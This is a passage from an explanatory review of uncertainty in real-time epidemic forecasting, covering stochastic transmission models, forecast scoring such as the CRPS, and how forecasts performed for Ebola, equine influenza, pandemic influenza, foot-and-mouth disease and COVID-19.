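| Liberia | 1.59 (1.57–1.60) | 2.06 (1.93–2.27) |
| Sierra Leone | 2.53 (2.41–2.67) | 1.71 (1.40–1.82) |

The intervals don't overlap in any of the three countries. Differences in the models and data explain some of the gaps, but the early interval for Guinea was almost certainly too narrow, at a nineteenth of the width of the later one. Taylor and colleagues describe their intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty because they leave out reporting errors. Their eight-week projections contained the later case counts in Guinea and Sierra Leone but were much too high in Liberia, probably because transmission had already fallen.

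Many early Ebola analyses fitted deterministic models to the running total of cases, and a simpler example shows how this produces such narrow intervals. Suppose the expected number of new cases is the same in each of ten weeks, and the weekly counts vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 10. The average of the ten counts estimates the expected number with a standard error of 3.2. Fitting a straight line from zero through the ten running totals gives an estimate that is almost as good, with a true standard error of 3.4. But the usual formula treats the totals as ten independent measurements and gives a standard error of about 0.6, which makes the interval about six times too narrow.

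The running total also hides reporting noise, as King and colleagues found in simulated outbreaks. A sum of many weeks looks smooth, so the fit greatly overestimates the precision of surveillance, and the forecast understates the observation noise too. Both errors add to the one a deterministic model makes by leaving out process noise, and the smooth fit makes them hard to notice.

### When the transmission rate drifts

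Everything so far has treated $R$ as an unknown constant. In a real epidemic it changes, and nobody records most of the causes in a form that a model can use. Dureau, Kalogeropoulos and Baguelin (2012), in *Capturing the time-varying drivers of an epidemic using stochastic dynamical systems*, let the transmission rate in an SEIR model drift at random:

$$
d\log\beta_t=\sigma\,dW_t
$$

Here $W_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The logarithm of the rate changes over one day by a normal random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Using the logarithm keeps the rate positive and makes a given step the same percentage change whether transmission is high or low. They kept the rest of the model deterministic, arguing that chance in individual infections averages out in a large epidemic. All the process noise therefore comes from unrecorded influences on transmission.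 They fitted the model to the 2009 influenza pandemic in England with particle MCMC.

The step size $\sigma$ controls how closely the estimated rate follows the data. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, the rate is nearly constant and the model can't reproduce the effect of a lockdown, but if it is large, the rate follows every irregularity in the reports. The model can estimate $\sigma$ because a change in transmission affects all later weeks, while reporting errors are independent from week to week. In a short or very noisy record, the two are hard to tell apart, so the model may mistake some reporting noise for changes in transmission, which inflates $\sigma$ and widens the forecast.

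The size of $\sigma$ matters more in longer-range forecasts. The table continues the earlier example, with a mean $R$ of 1.5, and shows the approximate standard deviation of the logarithm of new infections from each source alone. In the drifting column, today's $R$ is known but changes by about 10% per generation.

| Generations ahead | Chance, 20 infectious people | Chance, 500 infectious people | $R$ unknown but constant | $R$ drifting |
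| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 1.96 |

The effect of chance levels off as the epidemic grows. The effect of an unknown constant grows in proportion to the number of generations, and the effect of drift grows faster still, because each step in the drift affects all later generations. After ten generations, a standard deviation of 1.96 on the natural-log scale means that outcomes seven times the central forecast, or one-seventh of it, would not be unusual.

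Forecasters can avoid this by stopping the random walk on the day of the forecast and holding the transmission rate at its last estimated value. Funk, Camacho and colleagues did so in *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* (2018) for the Ebola Forecasting Challenge, a 2015 exercise with simulated epidemics based on the one in Liberia. Their model had the same random walk on the logarithm of the transmission rate, and they simulated 10,000 futures assuming that nothing would change.

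In the three-part split, stopping the walk removes future process noise but leaves considerable uncertainty about the present state. A person infected today will develop symptoms about six days later and appear in the reports about a week after that, so the data hardly constrain the transmission rate over the most recent 13 days. Over that period, the estimated rate mostly follows the random walk. If $\sigma$ were 0.1 a day, the last value could be half or double the value 13 days earlier. The forecast holds this last value fixed for its whole length, so the uncertainty compounds like that of an unknown constant $R$.

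The approach also ignores the trend. Funk and colleagues found that their longer-range forecasts tended to be too high, probably because the reproduction number fell during all the simulated epidemics. They suggest averaging the rate over the last few time points, or estimating $\sigma$ from recent data only, since the large changes early in an epidemic may not be typical of its decline.

They also suggest an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which pulls the rate back towards a central value and so stops the forecast range from widening indefinitely. Dureau and colleagues mention this option too. With daily steps of 0.1 in the logarithm of the rate, an ordinary random walk gives a 95% range of about 0.2 to 5 times the starting rate after ten weeks. If the logarithm also moves 5% of the way back to its centre each day, the range never exceeds about 0.5 to 1.9 times the central rate. This only helps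 if the forecaster has reason to believe that transmission will return to that centre, which it may not do after a new variant or a lasting change in behaviour.

*Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) evaluates the forecasts the team made during the Ebola epidemic in the Western Area of Sierra Leone. It compares versions produced from the same set of fits, which either continued or stopped the random walk in the transmission rate, started from the last rate or a recent average, and included or left out chance in individual infections and reports. The starting point was itself very uncertain. For early November 2014, the median estimate of the reproduction number was 1.3, with a 90% interval from 0.4, at which the outbreak would soon end, to 3.7, at which it would nearly quadruple every generation. Even the better versions were reliable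 for only one or two weeks ahead.

### What more data could remove

The random walk makes the line between chance and ignorance hard to draw. A government's decision to close markets next week is random in the model, but an official who has seen the plan already knows about it. Steyn, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A decision-theoretic framework for uncertainty quantification in epidemiological modelling*, which appeared in a journal in 2026, propose a definition that avoids this problem. They define uncertainty as the loss a forecaster should expect after making the best possible estimate from the data available:

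$$
h\left[p(z\mid y)\right]=\min_a\;E_{p(z\mid y)}\left[\ell(a,z)\right]
$$

Here $z$ is the unknown quantity, $a$ is the estimate, and $\ell(a,z)$ is the loss from choosing $a$ when the truth is $z$. If the loss is the squared error, the best estimate is the posterior mean and the uncertainty is the posterior variance, so the variances used so far are a special case. Other losses suit other decisions. If the loss is proportional to the size of the error, but four times as large for underestimating $R$ as for overestimating it, the best estimate is the 80th percentile of the posterior, or about 1.67 in the example where the mean is 1.5.

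The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount that some specific additional data would remove:

$$
\text{reduction}=h\left[p(z\mid y_{\text{obs}})\right]-h\left[p(z\mid y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{miss}})\right]
$$

The uncertainty that remains after collecting the missing data $y_{\text{miss}}$ is irreducible. The missing data must be something that surveillance could collect, such as unreported infections or more wastewater samples. Rerunning the epidemic would also reveal the parameters, but nobody can do that, so Steyn and colleagues see little practical value in defining irreducible uncertainty by imagining repeated epidemics.

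Some uncertainty about parameters remains even when every case is reported. If 20 people cause 30 infections and surveillance records all of them, the estimate of $R$ is 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.27. More data on that generation cannot reduce this error, because there are no more infections to record. Uncertainty about $R$ that comes from unreported cases can be reduced.

Before collecting the data, a forecaster can only calculate the expected reduction in uncertainty, by simulating possible values for the missing data from the current model, refitting the model to each, and averaging the results. More data never increases a Bayesian model's uncertainty on average, but a particular result can increase it. Suppose 20 people test negative for an infection and the prior for its prevalence is flat. If the next test is also negative, the posterior variance falls by 8%. If it is positive,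 which has a one-in-22 chance under the model, the variance rises by 75%, because the prevalence is probably higher than it seemed. On average, the variance falls by 4%.

Steyn and colleagues applied the framework to COVID-19 in New Zealand from 1 January to 1 March 2023. Wastewater results were available for 41 of the 60 days, from plants that served between 31,000 and 3.6 million of the country's 5.15 million people. Adding these results to the reported cases reduced the variance of $R_t$ by 16.9% on average. The largest daily reduction was 54.4%, but on some days the variance increased, by up to 12.6%. They then simulated 100 datasets in which the entire population's wastewater was sampled every day. Such sampling would be expected to reduce the variance by a further 14.6%, or by 29.4% compared with case reports alone.

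Since the width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, even complete wastewater sampling would make the interval for $R_t$ only about 16% narrower than it is with case reports alone. The simulation assumes that new sites would be as informative as the model predicts, so the gain would be smaller if health authorities had already chosen the most reliable plants. A health ministry could still use such a calculation to compare the benefit of more sampling with its cost.

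The variance split gives a rough upper limit on how much a better estimate of $R$ can improve a forecast. With 20 infectious people, knowing $R$ exactly would remove at most 35% of the variance in the next generation's infections, and with 500 it would remove up to 93%. If the number of infectious people is also uncertain, a survey to count them may help more than a better estimate of $R$.

### When the model may be wrong

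All these calculations assume that the model's structure is correct, a limitation that Steyn and colleagues acknowledge for their framework. A flexible transmission rate can hide a structural error. If a model assumes that the whole population mixes evenly but the disease spreads through separate communities, the random walk in the transmission rate can still make the model fit the data, and the error then appears in the results as process noise. Funk and colleagues warn that their random transmission rate could mask mistakes in the rest of their Ebola model.

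Comparing simulations from the fitted model with the real data can expose such errors. King and colleagues simulated epidemics from their fitted Ebola model and found that the weekly counts fluctuated much more than the real ones in Guinea and Liberia. The actual epidemics moved between local hotspots, which a model with even mixing can't reproduce. That model had too much noise, but a model can also have too little, as the New Zealand cattle model probably did.

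One way to include uncertainty about structure is to fit several models and weight their forecasts. If model $k$ has weight $\pi_k$, mean forecast $\mu_k$ and variance $V_k$, the law of total variance gives

$$
\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\sum_k\pi_kV_k+\sum_k\pi_k\left(\mu_k-\bar\mu\right)^2
$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the weighted average of the means. Suppose one model forecasts 750 infections and another 500, each with a variance of 10,750, and they have equal weights. Their disagreement adds 15,625, which is more than either model's own variance and accounts for 59% of the total.

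*A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* combines an SEIR model and a Hawkes process, updating their weights as data arrive. Standard Bayesian weights depend on how well each model predicted all the data so far, and they soon settle on a single model. If one model gives each day's count 10% more probability than the other, the odds in its favour are about 300 to 1 after 60 days. That would be reasonable if one of the models were exactly right, but one may be better during rapid growth and the other during a steady decline. The paper therefore bases the weights only on the latest observation, which would make the odds in the 60-day example 1.1 to 1. However, one unusual count can then shift the weights sharply.

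For Irish influenza in spring 2024, the combined forecast had a typical error of 58 weekly cases over 14 weeks, compared with 64 for the Hawkes process and 89 for the compartmental model. For three weeks of COVID-19 in late 2020, its error was 166 daily cases, between the SEIR model's 160 and the Hawkes process's 172. On simulated data, neither the individual models nor their average predicted a sharp rise in transmission that began just after the forecast date.

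Disagreement between models measures structural uncertainty only where their assumptions differ. Both models here assume that surveillance detects every case and that transmission follows a random walk, so an error in either assumption would affect both forecasts without showing up in the difference between them. A third model with a reporting fraction would test the first assumption, but case counts alone might not distinguish it from the other two.

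## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Researchers test a forecast by fitting the model to the data up to some date and scoring it only on what happened afterwards. This can reveal an error that all the models share, which comparing them with each other can't. A close fit to the earlier data proves little, because a model with a drifting transmission rate can follow a wide range of case curves.

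Most tests are retrospective, meaning that researchers run the model on a finished epidemic and hide the later data from it. This is easier than forecasting a live outbreak, because health authorities have usually corrected the records by then, and the researchers know how the epidemic ended when they choose a model. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covers ten weeks of the second wave, reduced the effect of hindsight by announcing its scoring criteria in advance.

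### Scoring a forecast that is a distribution

The simplest check is coverage, which means that about 19 in 20 outcomes should fall inside the 95% intervals. But a forecaster could get full coverage by giving an interval from zero to the whole population every week, so a useful score also has to depend on how wide the intervals are.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the outcome, then

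$$
\mathrm{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|
$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. If the score had only this term, forecasters would do best by giving only their median. The second term removes this incentive by lowering the score as the forecast's spread increases.

Suppose three simulations of next week give 10, 20 and 60 cases, and the outcome is 20. Their distances from the outcome are 10, 0 and 40, which average 16.7. Two simulations drawn at random with replacement differ by 22.2 on average. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or $16.7-11.1=5.6$ cases. The table compares this forecast with a much narrower one.

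| Three equally likely values | CRPS if 20 cases occur | CRPS if 50 cases occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 20, 60 | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| 18, 20, 22 | 0.4 | 29.1 |

A CRPS of 5.6 cases might be excellent for a city and poor for a village, so researchers usually compare it with the score of a naive forecast that repeats the last observed count. A single number has no spread, so its CRPS is simply its error. If last week's count was 12, the naive forecast misses by 8. The skill of the first forecast in the table is then

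$$
\text{skill}=\frac{\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{naive}}-\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{naive}}}=\frac{8-5.6}{8}\approx0.31
$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that does only as well as the naive forecast has a skill of 0. Worse forecasts have negative skill, which has no lower limit.

Forecasting hubs, which collect predictions from many teams, usually ask for a median and a set of intervals instead of simulations. They use the weighted interval score, which *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) describes as an approximation of the CRPS. An interval's score is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval, so an interval of 10 to 60 scores 50 if the outcome is inside and 150 if the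 outcome is 70. The final score is a weighted average of the interval scores and the error of the median.

### Equine influenza in Australia, 2007

In September 2026, Theng and colleagues published a test of the model they had fitted to this outbreak by approximate Bayesian computation. They made four-week forecasts for four badly affected regions 3, 5 and 7 weeks after the first detection.

| Region | Horse properties | Infected by the end | Forecasts that were too high | How far ahead the model beat the naive forecast |
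| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney | 7,387 | 2,875 | Weeks 3 and 5 | About half a week |
| Central Coast, Maitland and Newcastle | 6,549 | 1,293 | Weeks 5 and 7 | Not at all |
| Tamworth | 2,317 | 582 | Weeks 5 and 7 | About one week |
| Hunter Valley | 1,522 | 404 | None | Nearly all four weeks |

Six of the 12 forecasts were too high. Three were made before the region's peak, and the real counts fell well below their 95% intervals. The other three were made after the peak, from models that had fitted the peak poorly, and were only slightly too high. The intervals were widest at week 3, when they contained the later counts in every region except Sydney.

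The naive forecast was hard to beat partly because of a lucky error. The last count was too low because some recent reports had not yet arrived, and cases then fell towards it. If 100 properties caught the virus on the last day but vets had reported only 80, and the daily number later fell to 60, the naive forecast of 80 would miss by 20 instead of 40. The naive forecast would have done badly if the outbreak had kept growing, and it can never predict a surge. The skill figures are also averages over the three forecast dates. Since skill has no lower limit, one very bad forecast can pull the average down further than a good one can raise it.

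For the spatial forecasts, Theng and colleagues divided each region into grid squares and predicted the number of cases in each over the next one or two weeks. In squares that had cases, the model beat the naive forecast more often than not in most tests. In squares without cases, its one-week forecasts did at least as well as the naive forecast in over 90% of squares in the two smaller regions. That share was 19–75% in Sydney and 44–70% in the Central Coast region, depending on the date.

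Those last figures make the model look worse than it was. If a square truly has a 5% chance of a first case, a forecast of 5% is right. But 19 out of 20 such squares will have no cases, and in those the naive forecast of zero scores better.

The risk maps were poor at showing which properties would be infected next, but they generally showed which areas were in most danger. The exception was the Central Coast map at week 3, which was too vague to use. One likely reason the maps could generally identify the most endangered areas is that overestimating transmission raises the predicted risk everywhere, which changes the predicted number of cases a lot but the ranking of areas very little.

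### Ebola in Sierra Leone, 2014–15

Funk and colleagues published weekly Ebola forecasts during the epidemic. Their evaluation covers Western Area, where the outbreak lasted 27 weeks, and compares 16 ways of generating forecasts from the same model fits.

They located each outcome within its forecast distribution, rather than counting how many outcomes fell inside an interval. If the forecasts are well calibrated, outcomes land equally often in each tenth of the distribution. A statistical test gives a p-value, which is small when the outcomes bunch together more than chance would explain. They treated p-values of 0.1 or more as no evidence of a problem. The table gives the results for the best-calibrated approach, which left out chance in individual infections and held the transmission rate at its last value. It also gives the CRPS of two simpler models, an autoregression and a model that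 predicts no change in weekly cases.

| Weeks ahead | Calibration p-value | Forecast probability above the outcome | CRPS, Ebola model | CRPS, autoregression | CRPS, no change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.26 | 56% | 31 | 31 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 60% | 50 | 43 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 65% | 81 | 53 | 60 |

An unbiased forecast would have half of its probability above the outcome. The share reached 70% four weeks ahead and 72% five weeks ahead, and the p-value was below 0.01 from four weeks on. The one-week p-value of 0.26 is weak evidence of good calibration because it comes from only 24 forecasts.

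The team's published forecasts included chance in individual infections and in reporting, and they were miscalibrated at every horizon, with a p-value of 0.02 even at one week. This is surprising, because leaving out chance usually makes forecasts overconfident. Here, the drifting transmission rate had probably made the forecasts too wide even without chance, and including it widened them further. At one week, the spread of the best version was equivalent to a standard deviation of 91 cases, but its median missed by only 42 on average. For a normal distribution that wide, the average miss would be about 73.

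The autoregression had a better CRPS than the Ebola model for forecasts two or more weeks ahead, although its calibration was worse. It tended to predict too few cases, but its forecasts were much narrower. Funk and colleagues recommend rejecting miscalibrated models first and using the CRPS to choose among the rest. An SEIR model with a constant transmission rate did far worse than both the autoregression and the Ebola model, with a CRPS of 97 at one week and 160 at three weeks.

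### Pandemic influenza in Japan, 2009

*Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model* (Nishiura, 2011) shows that a forecast made before the peak can fail badly. The model has two unknown parameters, the initial reproduction number and the number of people initially susceptible. The data were weekly estimates of cases across Japan, extrapolated from 4,800 hospitals. The epidemic peaked in week 21.

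Six weeks before the peak, the estimated reproduction number was already accurate, at 1.14 compared with 1.13 from the complete epidemic. But the estimated number of susceptible people was 11.3 billion, about 94 times the population of Japan, and the forecast had at least 230 million people falling ill in the peak week. Both errors come from the identifiability problem, because case counts from a growing epidemic contain almost no information about how many susceptible people remain. By week 18 the forecast had the right general shape but was too low. The forecasts made at the peak (week 21) and after it (week 24) had 95% intervals that contained every later observation.

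Nishiura then repeated the week 15 forecast with the number of susceptible people capped at 120 million. The average error fell from 663 to 3.0, in the paper's units. Fixing the number at its final estimate of 83 million reduced the error to 1.3, compared with 0.5 for a fit to the whole epidemic. That estimate is about 70% of the population and agrees with antibody surveys, but a forecaster in week 15 would not have had it.

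### Ranking control measures

A forecast can be far off on the size of an epidemic and still rank control measures correctly. In *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks*, Probert, Jewell and colleagues (2018) tested this on the foot-and-mouth outbreaks in the UK in 2001 and Miyazaki in 2010. For each week of an outbreak, they refitted the model by data augmentation and simulated the remainder under six or seven policies, ranging from culling only infected farms to vaccinating within 10 km of each infected farm. They ranked the policies by the total number of animals culled, then repeated the simulations and ranking with estimates from the complete outbreak.

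With one week of UK data, the mean projected outbreak size under vaccination was ten times the projection from complete data. In Miyazaki, the early projections tended to be too low, and their distribution had two peaks because the virus might or might not reach new areas. Even so, the model ranked vaccination first in the UK at every date, and by week 5 its full UK ranking of policies matched the one from complete data. In Miyazaki, the model identified the three best policies by week 2.

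An error in the transmission rate affects every policy in the comparison. If the model projects 5 million culls under one policy and 8 million under another when the true numbers are 500,000 and 800,000, the first policy is still better. The ranking holds only if the size of the epidemic doesn't change which policy is feasible. A cull that relies on teams reaching 300 farms a day may be the best choice in a small outbreak and useless in a large one.

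The early UK projections could still have misled a minister. In week 2, the projected results overlapped for four policies, including the legal minimum of culling infected farms and their dangerous contacts. The minimum would have looked almost as good as vaccination and much cheaper, but the complete data showed that it performed very poorly. The gap was clear by week 3, which Probert and colleagues attribute mainly to better knowledge of where the undetected infections were. The week 2 fit had placed some of them in the north of Scotland, but the week 3 fit did not.

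The test has two weaknesses. The correct ranking came from the same model, so the test would not reveal a flaw in the model that affected both rankings. The measure of success also favours vaccination, because the simulations counted vaccinated animals as saved and assumed that the vaccine was 90% effective.

### Transmission models against statistical ones

The Ebola study compared one transmission model with a few simple alternatives, and larger comparisons have since appeared. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) simulated 324 outbreaks and used 14 models to forecast hospital numbers. All the compartmental models ranked higher at 14 days than at 7, and all four autoregressive models ranked lower. But the best-ranked model on the weighted interval score at both horizons was an autoregression that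 also used data on infections and travel. It received those data without noise or delay, and it lost accuracy when the researchers delayed the data.

In Sierra Leone, by contrast, the autoregression improved relative to the transmission model as the horizon grew. I think this is because the epidemics ended for different reasons. Many of the simulated outbreaks infected a large part of the population, and a compartmental model can predict the resulting slowdown because it tracks how many people are still susceptible. In Western Area only a small proportion of people caught Ebola, and transmission fell because of hospital beds, public awareness and changes in behaviour, none of which the model could predict.

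Results for mosquito-borne diseases are mixed too. In *Identifying Key Factors in Predicting Chikungunya and Zika Transmission*, a transmission model that used temperature and rainfall clearly beat naive baselines, matched standard statistical forecasts for chikungunya, and did slightly better than them for Zika. *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* concludes that autoregressive models often do best at short range, and that renewal models need careful specification to compete. With monthly data, several generations of infection fall within one time step, so the assumed delay between cases matters a lot.

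Neither type is consistently more accurate. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, the top individual models in the US COVID-19 hub have included autoregressions, machine learning models and a renewal model. Béchade and colleagues cite an evaluation of 27 models of US deaths in which about a third failed to beat a naive baseline and an ensemble, which combines several models' forecasts, did best on average. In their own tests on real COVID-19 data, the median forecast of all the models they tested was the most accurate.

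In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) recombined forecasts that teams had submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub for five countries between March 2021 and March 2022. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat a baseline that repeated the last value. Most of the gain came from increasing the number of models from two to four. Mixing transmission models with statistical ones brought no clear benefit, although few ensembles of a single type were available for comparison. Choosing the models that had done best over the previous four weeks did not help consistently either, probably because a model's recent accuracy is a poor predictor of its future accuracy.

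### Why forecasts are too high before the peak

Over-prediction before the peak occurred in the equine influenza, Ebola and UK foot-and-mouth results, in Nishiura's week 15 forecast, and in the New Zealand cattle forecasts. Nishiura's week 18 forecast and the Miyazaki results are exceptions, but over-prediction is common enough to need an explanation.

Arithmetic partly explains why forecasts run too high. Any model that extends the current trend will make its largest errors just before a peak, and they will be overestimates. Suppose there are 100 cases a week, growing by 50% a week. The forecast for four weeks ahead is 506 cases a week. If growth stops after one week, the true number is 150, so the forecast is 356 too high. If the 100 cases are instead falling by 30% a week, the forecast is 24. If the fall stops after one week, the true number is 70, so the forecast is only 46 too low. Funk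 and colleagues add that modelling the logarithm of the transmission rate skews the forecast, because it allows very high values.

This explains why the errors are large, but not why growth slows earlier than the models expect. Researchers have suggested several reasons.

**Control measures.** A model that doesn't include a future policy can't predict its effect. In the summer of 2014, one projection warned of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The three worst-affected countries reported almost 30,000 in total. Theng and colleagues likewise suggest that their pre-peak forecasts show what could have happened without movement restrictions. This is only partly convincing, because officials stopped horse movements as soon as they detected the disease, so every fit used data from after the ban. The ban explains the forecast errors only if its effect built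 up slowly. Gradual improvements in hygiene and compliance seem at least as likely an explanation, since the model already allowed for vaccination.

The Ebola results are the strongest evidence that changes in behaviour make these forecasts less accurate. The estimated reproduction number fell almost continuously, from 2.9 in August 2014 to 0.6 in early January, but each forecast assumed it would stay constant. The case data don't show how much of the fall came from cautious behaviour and how much from extra hospital beds, and a forecaster would need to predict both.

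When some individuals or farms are easier to infect than others, an epidemic can start shrinking while a model that treats them all as identical still predicts growth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 farms are ten times as easy to infect as the rest. By the time 15% of all farms have caught the disease, 63 of those 100 will be among them, and the total susceptibility of the uninfected farms will be 38% lower than that of the original 1,000. A reproduction number that started at 1.5 will have dropped to 0.93, so the epidemic will be shrinking. A model with identical farms would put the number at 1.28 and predict further growth. This could matter in Sydney, where 39% of horse properties caught the virus. It is a weaker explanation for Ebola, unless the virus was running out of people to infect within particular neighbourhoods.

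If the share of infections that gets reported falls, a correct forecast of infections will look too high. The blood surveys make this plausible for New Zealand. It remains untested for the equine and Ebola forecasts, because neither evaluation compares cases with a separate measure of infections. Late reports usually make forecasts too low.

Weak priors allow absurd parameter values until the data rule them out. Nishiura's forecast of billions of infections used no priors at all, which has the same effect. The UK foot-and-mouth analysis used deliberately uninformative priors, and its tenfold overestimate came after one week of data. Weak priors should matter less as data accumulate, but in the Central Coast region the forecasts got worse. The week 3 interval contained the later counts, while the forecasts at weeks 5 and 7 were narrower and far too high because the added data had narrowed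 the estimate of a transmission rate that was about to fall.

Weak priors probably explain the largest errors of the first weeks, and changes in transmission explain most of the later ones. Better priors for biological constants would not fix these later errors. In the simulated outbreaks of Béchade and colleagues, a compartmental model given the true recovery rates did hardly any better than one that estimated them.

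### Which remedies have been tested?

Nishiura's limit on the susceptible population is the clearest success, though the evidence comes from a single epidemic. It is easy to apply because the size of the population is almost always known. More informative priors have a less consistent record. Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, fitted deterministic models to two simulated and four historical epidemics. Before the peak, Bayesian fits tended to forecast better than least squares, especially those with uniform priors, which did better than those with priors centred on published values. In one simulation, just after the peak, the Bayesian 95% intervals contained all of the next ten days' case counts, while the least-squares intervals contained none.

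After the Ebola Forecasting Challenge, Funk and colleagues suggested averaging the transmission rate over recent weeks, but doing so made their Sierra Leone forecasts worse. At two weeks ahead, the calibration p-value dropped from 0.14 to 0.03 with a two-week average and to below 0.01 with a three-week average. The rate was falling, so an average of past values was too high. They have not tested projecting the decline forward instead.

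Combining models has the most evidence behind it, but an ensemble can't correct an error that most of its members share. Changing the models' weights as the epidemic develops might help. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) did this with ten models and improved interval coverage. The test was retrospective and did not account for later revisions to the case data, which would affect both the weights and the forecasts in a live epidemic.

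Theng and colleagues propose letting the background transmission rate change over time, or fitting only to data from after the latest policy change. Neither has been tried on the equine outbreak. Fitting only to recent data would remove outdated information, but it would leave little data just after a new policy, when officials most want to know whether it is working.

Scoring forecasts during the epidemic would also help. Funk and colleagues found that the ranking of their 16 versions hardly changed from early in the outbreak, so they could have noticed that the published version was poorly calibrated and replaced it. They also made forecasts for other districts in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Guinea, but could not evaluate these in the same way because they had kept the full set of simulations only for Western Area.
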